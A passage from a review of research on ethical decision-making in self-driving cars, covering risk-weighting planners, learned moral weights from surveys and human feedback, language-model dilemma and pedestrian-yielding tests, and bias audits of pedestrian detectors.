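The other road users in these scenarios follow fixed paths, whatever the self-driving car does. This makes the comparison fair, because if the selfish planner hits a cyclist and the ethical one doesn't, the cyclist's behaviour can't explain the difference.

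The test also creates situations that would almost never occur in real life. In one scenario, the car has to turn left between two oncoming vehicles because the driver behind will hit it if it waits, whereas a real driver would brake. The test therefore probably exaggerates the harm to a car that slows down or stops, which is often how a car protects a cyclist. Recordings of real traffic have the same problem, because the people in them were reacting to whatever was there at the time, not to the car being tested.

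The fixed traffic also prevented the researchers from testing the responsibility term. If no other road user can avoid a collision, the self-driving car always has to, so dividing the responsibility makes no sense. The researchers hope the term will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. Testing this would require real pedestrians or simulated ones who learn from the car's behaviour, because fixed traffic can show how a planner distributes risk in a given scene but not how people would change their behaviour once such cars were common.

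### Are these still the philosophers' principles?

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the Munich planner in February 2023 and a critical comment on it, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023), in August. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the comment as objecting that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other.

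The first criticism is convincing for maximin, which Rawls never meant to apply to single collisions. The person who is worst off in one possible collision may be rich, healthy and very unlikely to be hit. The simulations suggest that using the principle out of context also has practical drawbacks.

The principles do conflict, as trajectories A and B show. Geisslinger argues that they must be combined because each fails alone. This is reasonable, since people often weigh conflicting considerations. But when Bayes favours one trajectory and equality the other, the choice depends on the weights, which neither principle can justify. Medical ethics has had a similar dispute, and Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of it. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed that doctors balance four principles in each case, and Bernard Gert and his co-authors replied that a list of principles gives no guidance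 when they clash unless a theory connects them.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to road users, and their critics may hold a similar view. In a later book, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom the cars should save. Franziska Poszler, who helped design the Munich planner, has since proposed a new decision model in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024). She also lists value-laden terms that such decisions depend on but that still need a technical definition.

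### Seeing the risk from the other side

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the Munich planner judges everyone's risk from the car's own perspective. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through a slower car's blind spot and then pulls in ahead. The self-driving car has tracked the other vehicle throughout, so the manoeuvre seems safe, but the other driver has only just noticed it and can't predict what it will do next.

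They add that the Munich planner doesn't account for differences in how badly the two sides would be hurt. This criticism is unfair, because the planner's harm model assigns different harms to a cyclist and a driver in the same collision. But the planner does leave out what the other person can see, which they try to include in their own planner by estimating how uncertain others are about its movements.

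The planner was tested in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merging situations and 65 recordings from an American motorway. An egoistic setting minimised risk from the car's perspective, an altruistic setting minimised risk from other road users' perspective, and a collective setting minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain the other road users were.

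These percentages have different starting points, so they don't prove that the total risk fell. But Tolksdorf and colleagues also measured overall risk, and in every comparison it was equal or lower with the collective setting than with the egoistic one. The altruistic setting had the worst overall results because it exposed the car to much more danger with little extra benefit to anyone else. The unselfish settings didn't slow the cars much. At the T-junctions, cars with the collective setting covered about 52 metres on average, almost the same as egoistic ones, while altruistic cars covered between 46 and 51.

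The planner drives more boldly when it assumes that other road users can predict its movements. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when their uncertainty about its movements was low and waited for a wider gap when it was moderate or high. Good drivers do this too, but they can look for a sign that the other driver has seen them. The researchers set the uncertainty by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scene, because models of what other road users expect are still at an early stage. If a real car assumed that a driver looking at his phone had noticed it, it would take the narrow gap when that driver wasn't ready to react.

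The other road users again followed fixed paths, so the test couldn't show whether more predictable driving makes people react better. It also provides little evidence about cyclists, because the scenarios concern junctions, merging and motorway traffic.

### Reconsidering a plan

Where a car may not cross the centre line, the planners described so far could keep it behind a cyclist for as long as their rules or weights require. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have looked for a way to make the car re-evaluate that decision. They start from meaningful human control, an idea that comes from debates about autonomous weapons. One of its conditions is that a machine should respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

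*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about which reasons matter in driving decisions. Their answers fell into 13 categories, including obeying the law, fairness, local customs, comfort and emissions. One expert said that a car required to avoid all risk might never move, and another warned that too much stopping and yielding would disrupt traffic.

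The experts also watched a video in which a car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The road has solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, but there is no safe passing zone in sight. The case resembles Goodall's example of a branch in the road, except that the obstacle is a person who could get hurt. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the law. From their answers, Suryana and colleagues derived the principle that a car may break a traffic rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine important values. The German act is stricter, since the car would have to put itself in a safe state and ask a human.

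The researchers recruited the 18 experts through their own contacts and referrals. Seven worked in the Netherlands, where cycling is part of everyday life, and a panel from places where fewer people cycle might have been less patient with the cyclist.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, turned the idea into software. Their supervisor watches the planner and gives three scores between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's falls when the car comes within eight metres and falls further if it stays there for more than five seconds. The driver's falls after ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist:

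$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2\,(t-10)}$$

Here $t$ is the time in seconds that the car has spent that close. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor makes the planner search for a new trajectory, and the planner may then give the forbidden lane a lower penalty than before.

In one simulated encounter, the car without the supervisor stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal after 35 seconds. With the supervisor, it followed her for about 11 seconds until the driver's score fell too low, then crossed into the other lane, overtook her and arrived after 18 seconds. A passenger or regulator could understand from the recorded scores why the car overtook, which most cost functions do not make possible.

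The manoeuvre is open to question, since the driver's impatience triggered it and a cyclist might dispute the ten-second limit. The cyclist's safety score is also a poor guide to how the car should pass her. With the published constants, it is about 0.22 when the car is half a metre away and 0.27 at a metre and a half. Both are far below 0.7, so almost any overtaking on an ordinary road counts as a failure, and the score barely distinguishes a frightening pass from a decent one. A steeper curve with a shorter distance threshold would fix this.

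Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor detects a conflict but doesn't resolve it. It can't determine whether a gap in oncoming traffic is long enough or whether a hill hides another car. The planner still has to determine this, using whatever weights its designers have given it.

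## Training experiments: systems that learn moral choices from people or text

Someone had to choose the weights for all the planners tested in simulation. In a training experiment, a program works out the weights from people's judgments, or learns from a large body of text how to make moral choices. Most of these experiments used written dilemmas, still images or lists of numbers. Only one experiment described here let the system drive, in a simulator.

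### Letting models of voters vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed that a car settle a crash dilemma by holding an election among models of real people. Philosophers have argued about the right principles for centuries, so the researchers used public opinion instead. The car would hold the vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't resolve it.

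They began with about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website. They then fitted a model to each person's choices. The model describes an outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many women or doctors it would save and whether they were crossing legally, and it gives each number a weight. The probability that the person prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

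where $\beta$ is the list of weights and $\Phi$ turns a difference in score into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if $x$ scores one point more, it is 84%. Suppose a voter gives each life saved a weight of 0.5 and adds 0.3 if the people were crossing legally. Saving two jaywalkers scores 1.0 and saving one law-abiding pedestrian scores 0.8, so the model expects her to save the jaywalkers about 58% of the time.

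A car has no time to run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance. The car scores each option with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that, for models of this kind, every common voting rule would accept that option as a winner, so the choice among those rules doesn't matter.

In 3,000 test cases with two options, the averaged model picked the same winner as a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time. With ten options, the figure was 95.1%. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for the vote, but this agreement doesn't show that the winner was the right choice, or even that the individual models were accurate. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, which is little data for estimating 23 weights.

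### How an average passes on prejudice

Noothigattu and colleagues expect careless answers to cancel out across many voters. They may well be right, because people make different mistakes, but a prejudice that many people share will not cancel out.

Suppose 80 of 100 voters add one point for saving a doctor rather than a homeless person, and the other 20 think the difference should not count. If all 100 also give each life 0.5 points, saving one doctor scores 1.3 on average and saving two homeless people scores 1.0, so the car saves the doctor and lets the two homeless people die.

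Even a minority's prejudice can decide whom the car saves. If ten voters favour doctors and 90 want equal treatment, the average weight is 0.1, so the car saves the doctor every time it has to choose between one doctor and one homeless person. The 90 can't prevent this, because their votes count as zeros in the average rather than as votes against the ten. This could easily happen with real voters, since Bigman and Gray found that nearly everyone chooses equal treatment of men and women if the survey offers it.

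In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on millions of Moral Machine answers. It correctly predicted 77% of the choices in dilemmas it had not been trained on. They then generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and measured how each type of character changed the network's probability of saving a group, with group size held constant. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 12 percentage points and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4.

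Goel and colleagues traced some of these biases to particular parts of the network and hope that engineers can correct them there. Their results suggest this will be hard. Disabling the 45 neurons that they had linked most closely to the ranking of characters reduced the network's agreement with that ranking only from 92.1% to 90.8%.

Averaging is also unfair to minorities in a less obvious way. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, consider a population of two groups, each with its own set of weights. They picture each set as an arrow, so that the angle $\theta$ between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. Averaging produces a third arrow between them, which lies closer to the majority's. If the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, the angle $\varphi$ between the majority's arrow and the average follows from

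$$\tan \varphi = \frac{\alpha \sin\theta}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cos\theta}$$

and the minority gets its way in a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputed cases. If cyclists were 20% of voters and their arrow stood at 90 degrees to everyone else's, they would win about 16% of disputes. At 150 degrees they would win only 6%. The minority loses most where it disagrees most.

That calculation assumes people vote honestly. If people know how the others will vote, the majority can exaggerate its weights just enough to cancel the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever this kind of strategic voting reaches a stable result, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no reason to vote tactically, but they might if their answers controlled real cars.

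One alternative is to pick a voter at random and use that person's weights. This gives voters no reason to lie, and on average the minority wins in proportion to its size, but few people would accept choosing a car's moral rules by lottery. Feffer and colleagues don't recommend any voting rule as a full solution, and they think people with conflicting values also need to discuss them. Real groups are less uniform than the two in their model, but the researchers say the problem persists when opinions vary within a group.

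### The Ethical Decision Head

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies also use to make chatbots behave as people want. Their program would take over from a car's normal driving system when braking can't prevent a collision, and would either stay on course or swerve left or right.

The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios and turned each into 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians each action would hit. They trained the program on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40. Each scenario consists of a single decision, so the program never drove a car, even in simulation.

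A codebook listed the correct answer to every scenario under each of two moral theories. The utilitarian answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to keep course.

Separately, two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethics, compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethical one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which gives each action a score $R$. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores with the choices:

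$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

For two options, this is the formula that Gros and colleagues used for their Dutch survey, with rewards in place of utilities. In an invented case, keeping course (A) would hit two pedestrians and swerving (B) would hit one. The untrained reward model gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 1.2, so it predicts that a rater will choose A 27% of the time. If the rater chooses A, the model receives a penalty of $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.3. If she chooses B, the penalty is only about 0.3. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total penalty. If raters choose A in three out of four such cases, A's reward ends up about 1.1 higher than B's.

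The researchers then trained the policy, the network that selects the action. It tries actions in the training scenarios and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a higher reward than expected. The reward model supplies 70% of the reward, and a fixed formula for safety supplies the rest. If the formula gives swerving 1 and keeping course 0, while the reward model gives them −0.5 and 0.6, the total reward is −0.05 for swerving and 0.42 for keeping course. The policy then learns to keep course and hit two people instead of one.

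After two million training steps, the policy chose the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained only on the environment's reward, agreement peaked at 90.3%.

Mbrice and colleagues blame the raters' omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as the tendency to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful action. They report that the raters preferred a car that kept course or sacrificed its own passengers to one that steered towards somebody, even when steering would have hit fewer people. They conclude that the policy learned ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

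### A policy that never turned left

Omission bias doesn't explain these results well. It should make a system reluctant to swerve in either direction, but the trained policy did swerve right. It never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the scenarios, and it's hard to think of a moral reason for preferring the right. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50% across the 200 scenarios, better than the trained policy did in its test.

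A faulty reward model is a more likely cause. During training, the reward levelled off while the policy's results by the utilitarian standard kept getting worse. Mbrice and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its data instead of a general pattern. That interpretation undermines their own conclusion, because a model that has fitted noise in the raters' answers has not faithfully learned the raters' ethics.

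Omission bias also differs from self-sacrifice. Steering into a wall to spare a pedestrian is an action, so someone who simply disliked acting would not favour it. *CogBias* separates omission bias from status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Keeping course is both an omission and the status quo, so a preference for it in these scenarios could reflect either bias.

The raters may have had an omission bias, but there were only two of them, and Mbrice and colleagues accept that the finding may not apply to anyone else. Visitors to the Moral Machine had only a weak preference for letting the car stay on course.

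The gap between 42.5% and 90.3% is also hard to interpret. The lower figure is a final test result on only 40 scenarios, so the true rate could be between about 29% and 58%, while the higher figure is the best point on a training curve. More importantly, the environment's reward already encodes the utilitarian target. The comparison therefore shows that a policy can learn a rule when engineers reward it for following that rule. This rules out a broken training set-up, but it is weak evidence about human feedback in general. A fairer comparison would use feedback from many raters, or from raters who had agreed to apply the codebook.

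The Kantian half of the experiment only tests whether the setup works, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, because a program can get every answer right without using any information about the scenario. The rule also represents Kant poorly. Their codebook requires the car to keep course even when the next lane is empty. The rule is based on the idea that nobody may use a person merely as a means, but a car that swerves into an empty lane uses nobody. The researchers' own formula for a Kantian penalty, which they left switched off, penalizes swerving only if the car hits someone.

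### Language models on written dilemmas

Large language models learn mainly from text that includes many moral opinions. Researchers have tested them by describing Moral Machine dilemmas in words and asking whom the car should save. An early test, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), found that four models shared people's general preference for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives, but their preferences tended to be more rigid than people's. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reported that models' preferences changed with the language of the question.

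Larger models agree with people more. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 written dilemmas to each of 75 model versions, ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For each version he estimated the effects of the same nine factors as in the Moral Machine, such as age, sex and legality. He then measured the distance between the model's nine effects, $m_k$, and the human ones, $h_k$:

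$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

The distance shrank in proportion to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the model's size. A model ten times larger was therefore about 21% closer to human preferences, and halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type.

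Part of this trend may have little to do with morals. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that answers in such tests depend heavily on how the question presents the options. Even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers. A small model that is easily confused by such details will answer inconsistently, so its nine effects will be close to zero and far from people's. A larger model could then come closer to people's effects just by answering more consistently. Takemoto found that results varied less among large models, but left open whether those models share more values with people or are only more consistent.

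### Fine-tuning on a moral rule

Instead of accepting whatever preferences a language model has, engineers can train it further on examples of a chosen principle. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024. They made one selfish version and one moral version, using 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma for each. The moral version values an action by

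$$U = (1 - \kappa)\,u_{\text{self}} + \kappa\,u_{\text{same}}$$

where $u_{\text{self}}$ is the payoff it expects, $u_{\text{same}}$ is the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The researchers take $u_{\text{same}}$ from Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

Suppose a player gets 75 if both players cooperate, 30 if neither does, 90 for exploiting a cooperator and 20 for being exploited, and expects the other to cooperate 30% of the time. Cooperating earns 36.5 on average and refusing earns 48, so the selfish version refuses. The moral version averages each of these figures with the payoff the player would get if both made the same choice. Cooperating then scores 55.75 (the average of 36.5 and 75) and refusing scores 39 (the average of 48 and 30), so the moral version cooperates.

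Lu and colleagues then gave both versions questions from the surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 200 times each. Both versions answered every time that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. The original GPT-4o did too, so this question couldn't show whether the training had changed anything.

The two versions did differ on questions about buying a car. The selfish version's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 out of 100 if a coworker was riding along, but only 20 if the passenger was a family member. The moral version scored 67 and 66. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that each version applied its principle to a new subject. But the moral version's scores were close to those of the untrained model, which were 71 and 66. And with a family member in the car, the selfish version's willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers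 was zero, although a selfish buyer should want that car. Training on games clearly changed the answers, but not in a way that could have been predicted from the principle.

### A driving agent with Confucian advice

Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, went further and had a language model make the driving decisions. They also used a language model to extract key ideas from 131 Confucian classics, then condensed those ideas by hand into ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and trustworthiness. To make example cases, they selected 135 traffic situations from a motorway simulator and had a language model pick the principles that applied to each, explain its reasoning and choose an action. A co-author with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy checked and corrected the cases.

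At every step, the system finds the three cases in which the surrounding vehicles' positions and speeds were most similar to those in the current scene. It gives these cases and a description of the current scene to the language model, which chooses whether to change lane, accelerate, slow down or carry on. The language model receives no extra training.

The researchers tested the system in the same simulator, with 200 new runs in each of three traffic conditions. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions without a collision. The table gives the success rate for each condition and, for the densest traffic, an efficiency score, which reaches 10 when the car keeps up with the vehicles around it.

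| Guidance | Four lanes, light traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, densest traffic | Efficiency in densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 85.0% | 63.5% | 47.0% | 9.17 |
| Same situations, no philosophy | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% | 9.08 |
| Traffic safety rules | 88.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% | 8.82 |
| Instructions to drive cautiously | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% | 6.20 |
| Confucian principles | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 8.47 |

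The Confucian system matched or beat the others in every setting, though it drove somewhat more slowly. Caution alone doesn't explain its results, because the cautious instructions slowed the car much more and led to more crashes in dense traffic. In the densest traffic, the system gained 25 percentage points over the best earlier system. But 20 of those points remained when Bi and colleagues removed the philosophy, so most of the gain there came from the example cases and the way the system finds them.

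Strangely, advice based on traffic safety rules led to more crashes in dense traffic than no moral or safety advice. Even the best system crashed in more than a quarter of the densest runs. The results may depend a good deal on the wording of the 135 cases, and a second team that prepared its own Confucian cases could get quite different numbers.

The experiment tested safety but did not test fairness. The simulated road had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the car faced no dilemma in which someone had to be harmed. Principles such as benevolence might matter most on a narrow street with a cyclist, but nobody has yet tried the system there.

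### Whom a language model stops for

A system that learns from human text may also learn human drivers' biases. American studies have found that drivers are less likely to stop for Black pedestrians than for white pedestrians. In one study, Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer to cross. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models show similar biases.

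The researchers started with written descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They removed any mention of personal features and inserted one feature or combination at a time, so that two versions of a scene differed only in, for example, the pedestrian's sex. They then asked each model whether the car should stop.

Qwen-3, a small Chinese model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text didn't mention sex, but for only 61% of women. It stopped for 10% of people described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped for at least 99.6% of people in every disability category except "paralysed", where it stopped for 95%. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, though its rates differed by about half a percentage point between some religions.

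The models may have treated "paralysed" literally, as meaning that the person couldn't walk into the road. A literal reading can't explain why Qwen-3 also stopped less often for people with ADHD or people who don't speak. No plausible driving rule justifies those differences, so they count as moral bias.

Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that read images. They couldn't find photographs that were identical except for the pedestrian, so they had each model classify the pedestrian's features and, separately, decide whether the car should stop. They used only images that the same model had already classified as showing a pedestrian who wanted to cross and needed the car to stop to do so safely. On these images, Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the people it classified as having fair skin and none of those it classified as having the darkest skin. Another model chose to stop for 35%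 of women and 28% of men.

The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is weaker than that from the text test. For example, a model may guess "dark skin" more often in badly lit pictures, and the poor light could also affect its decision to stop. The very low rates show a more basic fault, because the models had just judged that the car had to stop, and a car that relied on them would endanger everyone at the crossing.

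Most of the models were small, partly because a car would have trouble running a large one, and none of them was driving. Larger or newer models might do better, as GPT-4o did in the text test. Still, some proposed driving systems have one model describe the scene to another. When the researchers had a model describe the street scenes, it sometimes mentioned the pedestrian's sex without being asked, so a personal feature could reach the driving decision even if no engineer had asked for it. GPT-4o refused to guess the features of people in photographs, which protects their privacy but meant the researchers could not run this test on it.

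### Agreement with whom?

Nearly all of these experiments measure success at least partly by agreement with people's answers or with a rule. LaCroix points out that Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's creators, said it was originally meant only to describe what people prefer. A system that reproduces those preferences perfectly also reproduces the preference for people of high status.

Noothigattu and colleagues reasonably defend their approach on the grounds that someone has to decide what the car does. They want designers to add legal and moral principles over time, with the vote as a fallback, and they question whether sex and profession should count at all. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* objects that leaving out a feature such as race is itself an ethical choice by the designers, and that the resulting values neither describe the culture accurately nor rest on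 ethical grounds. The objection is right that the data can't justify leaving a feature out, but a law can, as German law does for personal features in a crash.

Mbrice and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they treat the utilitarian answer as correct and raters' departures from it as bias. But the German commission forbade cars to sacrifice one person to save several, and Kriebitz and colleagues think German law can plausibly be read the same way. A rater who wanted the car to keep course may have given an answer closer to that law than the one in the codebook. Danks and London argue that, in general, calling something biased means little without naming the standard it departs from.

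A single score for agreement hides this problem. A language model can move closer to people on Takemoto's measure by giving more weight to the number of lives, or to whether the victim is an executive or homeless. A carmaker could use his nine separate effects to see which had happened. It could then accept agreement on the number of lives, where the law allows it, and reject a model that had learned to prefer executives.

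## Audits of perception: which people the car fails to see

The planners tested in simulation received everyone's position, but a real car has to find people itself, using programs called detectors that search camera images or other sensor data. A planner can't protect people the detectors miss, even if its weights are fair, so auditors check whether detectors miss some groups more often than others.

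### How an audit works

An auditor starts with street images in which someone has drawn a box around every pedestrian. She labels each pedestrian by group, such as child or adult, and runs the detector on the images. The detector draws its own boxes and gives each one a confidence score. A pedestrian counts as found if one of these boxes overlaps the original box enough, usually when the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find.

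To compare two groups, auditors often use the equal opportunity difference, or EOD. With MR standing for miss rate, the EOD for age is

$$\text{EOD} = \text{MR}_{\text{adults}} - \text{MR}_{\text{children}}$$

If a detector misses 100 of 1,000 adults and 60 of 200 children, its miss rates are 10% and 30%. Subtracting the children's rate from the adults' rate gives an equal opportunity difference (EOD) of −20 percentage points. An EOD of zero would mean that the detector misses both groups equally often. Some researchers subtract the other way round, so the sign alone doesn't show which group is missed more often.

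Auditors label people in photographs by what they can see. They can usually tell a child from an adult, but many disabilities aren't visible, and it is hard to tell whether someone is 60 or 80. Audits have therefore concentrated on children, sex and skin tone, and provide little evidence about old or disabled people.

### Children, women and people with darker skin

In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) compared 33 detectors on a standard set of photographs, partly in response to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The 24 most accurate all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. They also tended to miss women slightly more often than men, but that difference could have been due to chance. The photographs showed 589 pedestrians, only about 40 of them children, and were not taken from cars.

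Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger audit in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, a paper they later revised and renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets, with 19,524 labelled adults and 591 labelled children. Two people labelled the images independently, and a third helped settle disagreements.

In the revised version, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults on average. The gap is 20.14 percentage points, though the researchers describe it as a miss rate 20.14% higher for children. In relative terms, the detectors missed children about 85% more often. All eight did worse on children, and the gap is far too large to be explained by which 591 children happened to be in the images.

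The results for skin tone changed greatly between versions. The first version reported that detectors missed people with darker skin 7.52 percentage points more often. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of that difference, with gaps of about 31 and 28 points, while the other six had an average gap of 0.2. In the revised version, the large gaps for YOLOX and RetinaNet are gone. The average gap is below one point at every level of image contrast and in both dry and rainy weather, and it sometimes favours people with darker skin. The revised figures don't support the original title. The question remains open, though, because a 2019 study by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), did find worse detection of people with darker skin.

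The overall gap between men and women was only about one percentage point, but it was larger at night. In the first version of the audit by Li and colleagues, detectors missed about 20% of both sexes by day, and 36.55% of men and 40.05% of women at night. The gap between children and adults also grew from day to night, from 22.05 to 26.63 points. Gaps were also smaller by day in the revised version. However, the main night-time collection contained only 68 children, so the increase in the age gap could easily be chance. The increase in the gap between men and women is more convincing because it is based on more than a thousand people of each sex, though the audit doesn't explain it.

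Rain raised the average miss rate from about 18% to 29% for adults and from about 39% to 51% for children, so the average gap was almost the same as in dry weather. Three of the detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap in rain, which Li and colleagues suggest may mean that rain reduces bias. A more likely explanation is that the sample included too few children to detect the gap. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of about 20.

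A detector with a smaller age gap isn't necessarily safer for children. In the audit, Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, while CSP missed about 38% and 50%. CSP's gap is smaller, roughly 13 points compared with 21, but it misses almost twice as many children. Choosing it for the sake of equality would be levelling down. Brandão makes a similar point about the most accurate detector in his audit, which had a large age gap but still found more children than the next best.

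### Size, pose and hidden legs

Children may be harder to detect because they are small. Li and colleagues found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. But they didn't compare children with adults who appeared the same size in the image, such as a 1.1-metre child 10 metres away and a 1.76-metre man 16 metres away. If the detector found both equally often, size would explain the gap, and a sharper camera might help. If it still missed the child more often, it probably hadn't learned well enough what children look like. In either case, the detector is more likely to miss a child than an adult standing in the same place.

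Khoshkdahan and colleagues did control for size, but they studied pose instead of age. They used 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and inferred each person's pose from marked body points, such as knees and elbows. They tested eight detectors, including recent general-purpose ones, then repeated the test on only the pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, about half of them. The table gives the average gaps, in percentage points, when the detectors ignore boxes with confidence scores below 0.25. The last column combines these gaps with the changes the researchers report for larger pedestrians.

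| Missed more often | Compared with | Gap, all sizes | Gap, over 110 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and close together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Straight elbows | A sharply bent elbow | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Seen from the front | Seen from behind | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Among pedestrians larger than 110 pixels, almost all of the gap for leg position remains and the other gaps grow slightly, so small figures in the distance aren't the cause. Size still varies within this group, so the comparison doesn't control for it perfectly. The gap for people seen from the side is the most worrying, because someone crossing in front of a car usually appears that way. People standing with their legs together are often waiting at a kerb and may be about to cross.

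Hiding parts of the body affects detection more than pose does. On average, hiding an ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for a wrist, elbow or shoulder and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose. Parked cars often hide people's legs, and a car that hides an adult to the waist may hide a small child almost completely. Li and colleagues excluded heavily hidden pedestrians and anyone less than 50 pixels tall, so their audit provides little evidence about such children.

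The miss rate also depends on the confidence score required to count a detection. The detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues accepted every bounding box and 61% when they required a score of 0.75. Engineers who raise this threshold to stop a car from braking for shadows will also make it miss more people, and will change the size of the gaps in miss rate between groups.

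### How a detection gap defeats a fair planner

Suppose an adult and a child each face a risk of 0.05 if the car doesn't slow down. The detector finds the adult 90% of the time and the child 70% of the time, and the planner weights everyone's risk equally. Over many encounters, the planner counts an average risk of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the adult and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the child. The child's risk therefore counts for 22% less than the adult's, despite the equal weights.

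In a single encounter, the planner counts the full risk to a person it detects and none of the risk to a person it misses. If slowing down reduces the risk from 0.05 to 0.01 but adds a delay penalty of 0.02, slowing has a total of 0.03, so the planner slows for everyone it detects. It doesn't slow for the 10% of adults and 30% of children it misses. The average risk is then 0.014 for adults and 0.022 for children, which is 57% higher.

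Giving children's risk a higher weight wouldn't help here, because the car already slows for every child it detects and counts zero risk for a child it misses. A maximum acceptable risk, like the one in the Munich planner, fails for the same reason. A rule to drive slowly near schools would work better, since it doesn't depend on detecting a particular child. If the maker says its car protects everyone equally, the difference in detection is a moral bias, even though nobody wrote it into the cost function.

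### Seeing people more than once

Most of these audits tested research detectors on single camera images. A car takes many images as it approaches someone and can track the person from one to the next, so it has several chances to detect her.

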